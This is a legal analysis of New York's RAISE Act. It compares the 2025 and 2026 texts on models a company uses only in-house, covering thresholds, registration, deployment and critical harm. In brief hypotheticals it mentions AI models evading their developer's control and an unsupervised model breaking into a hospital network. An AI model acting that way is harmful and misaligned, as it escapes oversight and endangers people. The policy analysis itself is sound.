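# How New York's RAISE Act treats AI models used only inside the company, before and after its amendments

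## The two texts of the Act and the meaning of internal use

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on companies that develop the largest AI models. From 1 January 2027, the biggest of these companies must publish how they manage the risk of mass casualties or very large property damage, report certain incidents to the state, and register with a state office. Some of the Act's duties apply when a company releases a model to customers, while others concern models that only the company's own staff use. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the legislature rewrote how the Act treats these in-house models.

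A *frontier model* is, roughly, one of the most heavily trained models of its day. Computers train a model by using additions and multiplications to adjust its numerical parameters, called weights, until it produces useful output. New York sets the threshold at 10²⁶ of these operations, or a hundred million billion billion, and each version of the Act adds further conditions.

A company can use a model extensively before any customer sees it, and may decide never to sell it. Engineers use it to write and correct the company's software. Researchers use it to plan and run experiments, including experiments on how to train better models. They can also use it to produce worked solutions or graded answers as training data for a successor. Staff test its capabilities and risks too. Even if a model stays in-house, a thief can copy its weights, and a model with broad access to company computers can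 cause damage without any customer being involved.

*Internal use* means a developer's own use of its model, with no access for outsiders. Neither version of the Act defines the phrase. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill as the legislature passed it, does not contain the phrase. Its term "deploy" covers a developer's own use, with exceptions. In the replacement bill, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), "deploy" means only making a model available to a third party, and separate duties apply to "internal use".

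### How the Act came to have two texts

The *original text* is bill S6953-B/A6453-B, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The *amended text* is bill S8828, chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, which repeals the original Article 44-B of the General Business Law and replaces it with a new one.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the Act. The bill entered the Assembly on 5 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Senate on 27 March. Legislators took out clauses on outside audits and whistleblowers before both houses passed it on 12 June. The Senate vote was 58 to 1, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The bill went to Governor Kathy Hochul almost six months later, on 9 December. She signed it on 19 December, on condition that the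 legislature amend it.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains New York's regular procedure for this. The governor negotiates changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders and signs the bill as passed. The leaders then introduce a second bill, called a *chapter amendment*, to make the agreed changes. Bores introduced the RAISE Act's chapter amendment on 6 January 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026), and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate two days later. The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

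The new wording is modeled on SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. The law relies on disclosure and does not forbid developers to deploy dangerous models.

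According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. The sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a requirement to describe safety measures "in detail", and a new state office with broader powers than California's. That office is now called DIGIT and is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The sponsors lost a coverage test based on computing cost and the ban on releasing unsafe models.

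Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to her approval memo, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). She also spoke of a "unified benchmark" with California in a press release reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Industry lobbyists had also argued that state bills should be uniform to give companies certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

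The sponsors presented the outcome as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Their claim rests on the law's additions to California's wording. The law does add to that wording, but it is weaker in several respects than the bill they had passed in June.

The wish to match California explains more of the rewrite than the complaint that the original text was not specific enough. That complaint has some basis, since much of the original text relies on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", while the amended text lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address. But vagueness does not explain why the amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, or why they removed the ban on unreasonably risky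 deployment.

None of this explains why New York changed its approach to in-house models in particular. The passages of the memo that Berman and Oberfield quote do not mention internal use, and neither does the sponsors' statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Since the internal-use summaries match California's, as Cooley notes, the new approach seems to have come with the SB 53 wording.

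The amended text may change again. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Hochul said on 21 September 2026 that the state was considering additions, including emergency shutdown mechanisms for models that act out of control.

### Was the original text ever in force?

Section 3 of the original text said the Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. Lawyers gave their clients different dates at the time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave the date as 1 January 2027, but qualified it with "appears". Berman and Oberfield expected the law to become enforceable in the spring, and Alston & Bird (2026) gave 19 March without qualification.

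The amendment came too late to stop the Act from taking effect on the ninetieth day, 19 March. It reached the governor on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March. One of its sections replaces the ninetieth-day rule with the date 1 January 2027. Under the amendment's timing clause, that section took effect immediately, and no clause makes it retroactive.

On the plain wording, the original text was formally in force for eight days, from 19 March until Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. It will not come back into force in January, because its repeal takes effect on the same day as its postponed start. One could argue that it should count as never having started, because the legislature moved its start to 2027. The amendment has no clause on conduct during those eight days, so it is unclear whether the attorney general could still sue over it. A lawsuit would be surprising, because the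 governor and the legislature had agreed on the replacement three months earlier.

Published comment on the eight-day gap is hard to find. Cooley and Davis Polk (2026), both writing after the March signature, give the 2027 date but do not discuss the gap.

### An example company

A hypothetical company can be used to compare the two texts. It has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of $180 million. It has annual revenue of $2 billion and engineers in New York City. From 1 February 2027, its staff use the model in-house to write company code, build the model's successor, and run safety tests. No one outside the company has access.

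The amended text governs these facts. The "before" side of each comparison describes how the original text would have applied to the same company doing the same things on the same dates.

### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

Both texts address extreme outcomes, and most of a developer's duties refer to the definition of such an outcome. The original text uses the term *critical harm*. The amended text uses *catastrophic risk*, a definition that Cooley traces to SB 53. In the bill prints, the two definitions differ on almost every element.

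| Element | Critical harm (original text) | Catastrophic risk (amended text) |
|---|---|---|
| What the term describes | A harm | A "foreseeable and material risk" of a harm |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Money | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property; a fall in the value of equity does not count |
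| Number of incidents | No limit | A single incident |
| Developer's activity | Use, storage or release of a frontier model | Development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model |
| Causal link | Activity "caused or materially enabled" the harm | Activity "will materially contribute" to the harm |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
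| Conduct without meaningful human involvement | Any crime in the penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
| Escape from control | Not a separate route | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Limits | Harm by an intervening person counts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the person's conduct was foreseeable and preventable | Excludes risks from information already public in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from combinations with other software where the model did not materially contribute |

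Each definition covers some harms that the other does not. Suppose that the example company's model, while writing code unsupervised, breaks into a hospital network and 60 people die. That is too few deaths for critical harm under the original text, but enough for catastrophic risk under the amended text if the danger was foreseeable and material. Now suppose that the model commits hundreds of unconnected thefts over a year, with total losses of $1.5 billion. The original text would cover these losses because it did not require them to come from a single incident. The amended text probably would not cover them, unless a court treated the thefts as one incident.

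The list of crimes is also shorter in the amended text. Under the original text, arson by a model that controls machinery could have led to critical harm. Under the amended text, it would have to fit one of the listed offenses or one of the other two routes. But the amended text also adds a route for a model that evades control, with no need to show a crime or a weapon as well. The original text included evasion only as something to test for. The change matters for in-house models because they may work on the same computers that hold their own weights and the company's monitoring tools.

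The two texts also differ in which model's conduct counts. Under the original text, the second route to critical harm covered the acts of "an artificial intelligence model", which did not have to be a frontier model. If the example company had used its frontier model to build a smaller model that then committed crimes on a large scale, the harm could have qualified as "materially enabled" by the frontier model. Under the amended text, a frontier model must itself assist with a weapon, act without oversight or evade control.

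For a company that builds successor models in-house, the word "development" is probably the most important addition. Law-firm summaries are an unreliable guide to it because many mix the two texts. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* combines the new $500 million revenue test with the old definition of critical harm, which it words as harm from a developer's "creation, use, storage, or release" of a model. The bill as passed lists only "use, storage, or release". Davis Polk makes the opposite mistake, defining catastrophic risk by "use, storage, or release" and omitting development. A reader who relied on these two summaries would wrongly conclude that the amendments removed development from the definition.

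If the example company's successor model broke out of its training environment and did great damage while still in training, the company could have argued under the original text that it had only created the model, not yet used or released it. The attorney general could have replied that the definition of "deploy" listed training as an exception to "use", which would be pointless unless training were a kind of use. A court might have accepted either argument. The amended text removes this dispute by naming development, though the successor must still qualify as a frontier model.

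## Working out whether an in-house model is covered

Whether either version of the RAISE Act covers a model depends on how much computing went into the model, who trained it, and whether some of the work takes place in New York. A company can meet all of these conditions without giving any outsider access to the model. It has to check them first, because whether its own use counts as deployment matters only if the Act covers the model.

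### The model

Both texts set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the original also required the model's computing cost to exceed $100 million. The New York State Senate's print of the bill as passed defined that cost as the price of the final training run, at average published US prices for cloud computing when training began. A developer that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount would still have used market prices. The developer made the estimate itself, but it had to be reasonable. Failed runs and small experiments did not count. An earlier New York State Senate print, of the bill as introduced, instead priced all computing "used in training a model".

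The price condition mattered most for models just above the operations threshold. The example company's computing costs $60 million per 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, a model needed about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million, so the original text would not have covered a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have cost $90 million. If computing were cheaper, even larger models would have fallen outside the original text. The amended text has no price condition, so it covers the $90 million model.

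Developers usually keep training a model after the first run, either by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts the operations used in this later training toward the model's total. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations in the first run and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning a year later, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model crosses the threshold, perhaps after staff have used it in-house for months. The original text had no rule for adding up successive rounds of training. It counted only the cost of the final run, so a developer could have argued that each round should be assessed separately.

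The amended text is also narrower in that only a *foundation model* can be a frontier model. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The original text covered any AI model above its thresholds. A very large model built only to predict chemical reactions could have met the original definition, but it probably doesn't meet the amended one.

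The original text also had a rule for *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, regardless of how many operations it took. The amended text has no distillation rule, so a distilled model, like any other, must exceed 10²⁶ operations to count as a frontier model.

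### The developer

Under the original text, a large developer was a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. The spending condition was usually redundant, because a model that was not distilled counted as a frontier model only if its computing cost more than $100 million. The condition mattered for a firm that only distilled other companies' models. At $6 million per model, that firm would have become a large developer with its seventeenth model.

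The amended text has what Davis Polk calls "two-tiered requirements". Anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is also a large one if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any business in any place counts. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 therefore becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028.

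A frontier developer must also itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model for its staff is not a frontier developer.

The two texts differ more on the sale of an unreleased model. Under the original, a buyer of all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model replaced the seller as its large developer. The amended text has no equivalent rule. A company with $5 billion in revenue could buy a finished model, use it only in-house and have no duties under the Act, because it did not train the model. If it bought the developer instead, the developer would keep its duties and the buyer's revenue would count toward the revenue threshold.

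Both texts exempt academic research. The original exempted accredited colleges and universities anywhere, to the extent that they were doing such research. The amended exception covers only those in New York State, along with Empire AI, a consortium through which New York research institutions share computing. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model partly in New York would therefore have been exempt under the original text but is not under the amended one. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists an exception for state agencies. Neither text has a separate clause for them, but both define a "person" by a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that government bodies fall outside that definition.

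### The link to New York

Each text covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, "in whole or in part". The bill as introduced had no such clause.

Because the Act joins the activities with "or", developing or operating a model in New York is enough, so a model that the company never releases can be covered. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine described the required link to New York more narrowly, as making models "available to residents of New York". That reading would exclude all purely in-house models, but the statute's wording does not support it.

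The Act sets no minimum for "in part". If an engineer in New York City writes training code, the model is probably developed partly in the state. Neither text defines "operating", so it is harder to say where a model operates if staff in New York send it tasks and the servers are in Texas. The company could argue that it operates where the chips are, and the state could answer that it also operates where people direct it and receive its work. The example company does not have to settle this question, because its New York engineers also help develop the model.

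Some in-house models can still fall outside the Act because they lack the required link to New York, which is rarely true of released models. A product on sale across the United States will almost certainly reach someone in New York, but a company with all its staff and servers in California can keep an in-house model entirely outside the state. The clause also applies to individual models rather than whole companies, so the Californian company's public chatbot could be covered even if the unreleased model its engineers use to build the next chatbot is not. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that an out-of-state headquarters does not in itself exclude a company, since coverage depends on where the relevant activities take place.

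### Four cases

The following cases assume general-purpose models and development staff in New York.

| Case | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| The example company: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $180 million computing cost, $2 billion revenue | Large developer | Large frontier developer |
| A laboratory: $400 million computing cost, no revenue, no product | Large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
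| A firm still training its first frontier model: $800 million revenue | Not a large developer | Large frontier developer |
| A distilled model: $6 million computing cost | Frontier model | Not a frontier model |

The example company meets every test for coverage in both the original and amended texts. Its model exceeds the operations threshold three times over and the price threshold by $80 million, and its revenue is four times the amended limit. These results would be the same if the model had outside users.

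Suppose the laboratory spent its $400 million on the final training run of a single model. At the example company's prices, that pays for about 6.7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice what the example company used. Under the amended text, the laboratory still has none of the duties that apply only to large frontier developers. It does not have to publish a frontier AI framework, send summaries of internal-use risk to the state, or register. As long as it releases nothing, its two main duties are to report critical safety incidents and to avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general's civil penalties for breaching these duties apply only to large frontier developers.

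The result changes if an affiliate has enough revenue. For example, if a company with $700 million in revenue controls the laboratory, the laboratory is a large frontier developer. The revenue of an investor without control does not count, even if the investor paid for all the computing. The amended text does not define control, so a large minority stake with special voting rights could lead to a dispute.

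Mondaq expected both the spending test and the revenue test to exclude start-ups. That is right for most start-ups, but the spending test would have covered this one. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of risk from in-house models, because a model that a company does not sell earns no revenue directly. However, outsiders can often check revenue in published accounts, whereas under the original text the developer estimated its own computing cost.

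The firm with $800 million in revenue is in the opposite position. Suppose it plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations and has used 0.5 × 10²⁶ by 1 January 2027. Under the original text, it would not yet have "trained" a frontier model, so it would have had no obligations. Under the amended text, it is a frontier developer because it has started training and intends to pass the threshold, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer.

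The amended definition of a frontier model refers to one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and this firm's unfinished model has had only a quarter of the operations it will eventually get. If staff use early versions to write code, the company could argue that they are not using a frontier model yet. That argument is stronger for duties tied to using a model than for duties tied to developing one, because the Act's words on initiating training would have almost no effect if development began only once a model had passed 10²⁶ operations.

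Suppose the example company distills a smaller model from its own frontier model and gives it to staff because it is cheaper to run. The company spends $6 million on the distillation, which at its prices pays for 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Under the original text, the smaller model would still have been a frontier model, and the company would have had to meet the conditions for deployment before staff put it to ordinary use. Under the amended text, it is not a frontier model, even if it can do nearly everything the larger one can.

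The state might try to add the larger model's training to the total, since the amended text counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model". This would be difficult if the company had trained a new model on the larger one's answers. It would be easier if the company had cut parts out of the larger model and retrained the rest, because the result would be a modified version of the larger model. The original text's definition of distillation could cover both methods.

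If another firm had made the same $6 million model from the example company's output, and had trained no other frontier model, its model would have been a frontier model under the original text, but the firm would not have been a large developer, so the Act would have imposed no duties on the firm.

### The dropped duty before training

The bill as introduced had a rule for a person that was not yet a large developer but would become one if training went as planned, such as the firm with $800 million in revenue. Before training began, that person had to put a written safety and security protocol in place, publish it with redactions, and send a copy to the attorney general.

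This early protocol could leave out both the procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk and an account of how the tests dealt with misuse, modification and the creation of further models. The developer still had to describe its general protections and its cybersecurity, state its compliance requirements in enough detail for others to check them, and name the senior staff responsible. At the example company's prices, the newcomer's planned 2 × 10²⁶ operations would cost $120 million, so the rule would have applied to it.

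The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 no longer contained the rule. Under that version, a newcomer could have finished training its first model before it had any duties under the Act. The Act therefore no longer gave the public a way to learn of an in-house project before the model existed.

The amended text restores some early coverage by including developers that have only begun training. It has no separate pre-training protocol, but a company with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer as soon as training starts, with no grace period. The amended text therefore applies to high-revenue companies earlier than the text it replaced. A laboratory without revenue could have come under the dropped rule, but the amended text imposes no comparable duty on it.

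### Registration

The original text had no registration step, and neither does SB 53. Under section 1428 of the amended text, reproduced in Public.law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. These verbs cover in-house work, so the requirement applies even before a model is released. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* likewise describes the filing as due before a developer develops, deploys or operates a model in the state.

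The statement identifies the company, not its models. It must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners. A privately held company lists everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more, and those who did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more;
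- three contacts, who answer inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies.

DIGIT can ask for more than the items listed in the statute, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The listed items don't show how many frontier models a company has, what they can do, or whether staff use them.

A company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. If the example company opened a second New York office, it would probably have to file again. Training a more capable successor model would not in itself change any of the information on the statutory list.

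DIGIT publishes the names of the developers that have filed, but not their contact details. If a company has no public product, its listing may be the first official sign that it has trained, or started training, a frontier model.

Registered developers also pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act. The Act does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on revenue or some other measure. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the Act. If ten developers split that amount equally, each would pay about $1 million, though the total DFS charges may differ.

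After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or to correct false information, plus an amount equal to any unpaid assessments. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, or about 0.02 percent of the example company's annual revenue. Section 1428 is worded as a ban on unregistered work, but it sets out only financial sanctions. The attorney general might also seek a larger penalty by treating the missing statement as a document the company failed to transmit.

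The penalty clause applies to a person that develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", but the Act never defines that term. An unregistered company could argue that no such model exists. The more sensible reading is that the term means a frontier model of a large frontier developer, because the clause punishes the lack of a disclosure "as required by this section" and the section requires one only from those developers.

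Governor Hochul announced the registration requirement in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives 10 November 2026 as the portal's opening date. DFS has told large frontier developers operating in New York to register by 1 January 2027, a month before the example company's staff start using the model in their work. The company must therefore register by that date if its New York engineers are still developing the model.

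The state may take action against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. Finding these companies could be difficult, because the computing records of an unreleased model stay with its developer, and customers and outside researchers cannot test it as they can a released one. The bill as introduced would have required large developers to send the attorney general their updated total computing cost each year. The version that passed dropped that requirement, and the amended text does not replace it.

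A company that concludes its in-house model falls outside the Act does not have to tell DIGIT or write down its reasons. National Law Review advises developers to prepare a memorandum anyway, recording their computing assumptions, affiliates' revenue, connections to New York and any exceptions they rely on.

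## Working out whether in-house use counts as deployment

Once a developer knows that the Act covers its model, it has to work out whether using the model in-house counts as deployment. Under the original text, deployment triggered the duty to prepare safety documents and the ban on creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company with no customers could therefore have had almost the same duties as a company with millions. Under the amended text, a developer's own use is never deployment, and deployment mainly triggers a duty to publish a transparency report.

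### The original definition

In the New York State Senate's print of the passed bill, a developer deployed a frontier model if it either used the model or made it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition made an exception for three purposes:

- "training or developing the frontier model";
- "evaluating the frontier model or other frontier models";
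- "complying with federal or state laws".

The words "to use a frontier model" do not limit who the user is, so they cover an engineer who asks the model to repair the company's billing software. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) notes that Colorado's AI Act and a vetoed Virginia bill similarly define deploying as using, a definition that could include a developer's internal use.

The original text's definition of critical harm supports the same reading. It lists a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model, so the drafters already had "release" as a word for giving outsiders access. For the duties, they used "deploy" instead and defined it more broadly.

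People who described the bill publicly often mentioned only release. Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, wrote that companies would have to adopt protocols "before a model is released". Gounardes, quoted in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, asked why the state should let developers "release incredibly powerful AI tools" without basic safeguards. These remarks show which case people had in mind, but they don't try to define deployment. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause commentary on the bill, does define it, as "meaning externally, as in giving a third party access". That reading cannot be right, because it leaves the words "to use a frontier model" with no effect.

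The word "foreseeably" widened the part of the definition that covered outsiders. If the example company had given the model's weights to one university, knowing that researchers there pass files on to colleagues elsewhere, the state could have argued that the company had made the model foreseeably available to those colleagues too. That argument would not cover theft from well-guarded servers, because the company would not have made anything available.

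### Whether the exceptions covered the developer's own use

The exceptions come at the end of the definition, right after the words about third parties. Courts sometimes read a closing phrase as applying only to the words nearest to it. Under that reading, the exceptions would have covered only access by outsiders, such as a contractor who grades training answers, an independent tester or a regulator. Every in-house use, including safety tests, would have counted as deployment.

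The legislature can hardly have wanted all in-house use to count as deployment. If a test counted, the ban on unreasonable risk would have kept staff from testing a dangerous model to find out how dangerous it was. Reinforcement learning also involves using the model, which has to produce answers before they can be rewarded. Once the model had passed 10²⁶ operations, every further round would have counted as deployment, and staff would have had trouble finishing its training.

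The order of steps in the bill also supports the wider reading. Before deploying a model, a developer had to record its tests and their results, as and when reasonably possible, which assumes that some testing comes before deployment. The comma before "except" also suggests that the exceptions apply to the whole definition. A developer could almost certainly train and test its own model in-house without deploying it.

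### Using one model to build the next

The harder case is a developer using one model to build another. Suppose the example company's unreleased model is model A and its planned successor is model B. Staff use A to write B's training code, plan experiments for B, and produce *synthetic data* (training examples written by a model).

Read literally, the definition treats using model A to build model B as deployment of A. "The frontier model" refers back to the model in use, which is A. Using A to improve A therefore falls within the exception for training and developing, and using A to test either model falls within the exception for evaluating. No exception covers using A to build B.

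The best argument for this reading is the difference in wording between the two exceptions. The drafters wrote "or other frontier models" after "evaluating" but not after "developing", which appears a few words earlier in the same sentence. Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate.

The required safety protocol gives the literal reading some further support. Its testing procedure had to examine whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The legislature evidently saw a danger in using models to build models, so it would have been odd to exempt developers, who are best placed to do it. A developer could answer that the tests were also meant to cover what customers might do with a released model, so this argument is weaker than the one from wording.

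The opposite reading takes "the frontier model" to mean whichever model the developer is working on. On that view, staff who use A to train B are training a frontier model, which is the activity the exception was meant to protect. The company could make three arguments for it:

- Developers can use existing models for coding, data and experiments at nearly every stage of building a new one. An exception for development that left out this work would protect much less than its wording suggests.
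- The legislature removed the word "creation" from the definition of critical harm before passing the bill. That suggests it meant to regulate what developers do with finished models and not how they make new ones.
- A first violation could cost $10 million, and courts tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor when a law imposes penalties.

The argument from "creation" is weak, because building B with A is also a use of A, and the word "use" stayed in the definition. The argument from practice is better, but the literal reading would have caused less disruption than it seems, because a developer that had already released a frontier model would have had a safety protocol anyway. The developers most affected would have been those that kept a model in-house and used it only for research.

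The wording also counts against the company's reading, because the exception for evaluating includes the phrase "or other frontier models". The drafters had no reason to add that phrase if "the frontier model" could already mean any model the developer was working on. The literal reading is therefore more likely, though a court could have accepted the company's.

Even on the literal reading, some work is hard to classify. Suppose A grades B's answers to mathematics problems. Staff are using A to evaluate B if the grades go into a report on what B can do, but they are also using A to train B if the same grades are used in reinforcement learning. The original text has no rule for a use that does both, so a company could have described much of A's work as evaluation.

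The original text did not specify when a modified model became a new one, so the line between A and B can be unclear too. If the company makes B by continuing to train A, it can argue that B is a later version of A and that staff are still developing "the frontier model". That argument is much harder to make if B starts from random weights.

If staff use A to test B when B is half trained and still below the operations threshold, B may not yet be one of the "other frontier models" covered by the exception for evaluating. A court would probably not have applied the exception so strictly, since that would have discouraged early testing.

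Other laws raise similar difficulties. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines several laws and finds that rules that assume systems are developed and then deployed do not fit some systems well. Its example is a system that does operational work while also contributing to ongoing development, as model A does at the example company.

### The change from "reasonably necessary"

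The exceptions were narrower when the sponsors introduced the bill. Bores's Assembly bill, in the New York State Senate's legislative database, exempted use only "as reasonably necessary for" the three purposes, and Gounardes's Senate bill had the same wording. The first amended version, S6953-A, which the New York State Senate also publishes, changed "except as reasonably necessary for" to "except for" and kept the rest of the definition the same. The bill passed in June with the new phrase.

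The bill as introduced would have required a developer to show that it was using the model for an exempt purpose and that the purpose reasonably required that use. The passed version kept only the first requirement.

The difference matters most when a use has more than one purpose. Suppose the example company gives the model to its whole staff for six months of ordinary office work and saves the conversations as training data for the same model. Under the introduced wording, the state could have asked why a trial with fifty people would not have been enough. Under the passed wording, the company could have argued that all this use was "for" developing the model, since the definition did not require development to be the only purpose or even the main one. The state could have replied that an employee who drafts a contract with the model is using it for that purpose, whatever the company later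 does with the conversation. The state's argument seems better, but the company would have had more room to argue than under the introduced bill.

The change did not resolve whether using one model to build another counts as deployment. Both wordings exempted developing "the frontier model" and evaluating that model "or other frontier models".

A court that found the definition unclear could turn to the sponsor's memo and the floor debate. The New York State Assembly's page for the bill has sections for a memo and a chamber transcript. Published commentary on whether using one model to build another counts as deployment is hard to find. Mowshowitz does not raise the question, and it would not arise under his view that only outside access counts.

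### The amended definition

The New York State Senate's print of the amended text defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* gives a single definition of "deploy" for both laws.

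The amendments removed the words "to use a frontier model" from the definition of deployment, so the question of whether using a model in-house to build its successor counts as deployment no longer arises. Staff can use a model for that, for writing company software or for any other internal task without deploying it.

Other parts of the amended text confirm this. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "use" and "deployment" of a model as separate activities. A large frontier developer's published framework must also cover the decision to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The last four words would be redundant if deployment included internal use.

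Unlike the old exceptions, the new one requires the developer to show that developing or evaluating the model is the primary purpose of the access. The purpose that counts is probably the developer's, since the phrase describes why it makes the model available. If the outsider pays for access and may use the model in its own business, it will be hard to call the arrangement an evaluation, even if the outsider also agrees to send comments.

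The amended exception also covers only "the frontier model" and no longer includes "or other frontier models". Suppose the example company gives an outside laboratory access to A to test B. The original exception covered this as evaluation of another frontier model. Under the amended text, read literally, it is deployment of A, because the laboratory is not evaluating A. The same applies if the laboratory uses A to help build B. In this respect the amended definition is stricter than the original, although a company could argue that the legislature did not intend a test to require a public report.

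The amendments also removed the exception for complying with the law. A regulator that inspects the model is probably evaluating it, so the developer can usually rely on the remaining exception. It is less clear whether that exception applies when a court in a contract dispute orders the developer to give the opposing party's expert access to the model.

The amended definition covers access to the model, not to its output. The example company therefore does not deploy its model by selling software that the model wrote, because the buyers cannot use the model itself. It does deploy the model if it sells a chat service that passes customers' questions to the model, even though the customers never receive the weights.

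### Who counts as a third party

Neither text defines "third party". The amended text defines "person" and "affiliate" but does not specify whether an affiliate can be a third party. In ordinary usage, a third party is anyone other than the developer.

The gap mattered little under the original text, because using a model internally and giving outsiders access both counted as deployment. Under the amended text, it determines whether a model is deployed. A developer that keeps a model in-house has to consider everyone with access who is not an employee.

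**Contractors.** A self-employed programmer is legally a separate person from the company. But if the programmer works on the company's systems, under its supervision and only on its tasks, the work is hard to distinguish from an employee's and is better treated as the company's own use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) likewise groups contractors who have privileged access with employees, as possible insider threats. This is only modest support, because the guide deals with risk and not with the meaning of "third party".

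The New York State Senate's print of the introduced bill counted some contractors as employees, but only in its whistleblower section and only if they worked on the risk of critical harm. The legislature dropped that section, and the amended text has no similar provision.

Giving a contractor access to the model often isn't deployment, even if the contractor is a third party. Someone hired to grade training answers or test the model, for example, has access for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. An outside accounting firm is a harder case. If its staff may use the model only for the example company's accounts, the company can still argue that this is internal use, but if they may also use it for other clients, the firm is a third party.

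**Affiliates.** Suppose the example company's parent also owns an insurer, and the insurer's staff use the model to process claims. The amended text defines an affiliate as "a person" under common control with another, which suggests that the insurer and the developer are separate persons. The drafters also wrote an express rule that adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, but they wrote no similar rule for access.

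The company could reply that the revenue rule shows the legislature thought of a corporate group as one business. If the whole group uses the same systems and security staff, giving the insurer access may pose no more risk than giving another department access. Still, the insurer is probably a third party, because it is a separate legal person using the model for its own business. If so, the company would have to publish a transparency report about a model that no one outside the group can use. If a court disagreed, the insurer's use would presumably count as internal use, and the company would have to include it when assessing the risks of internal use.

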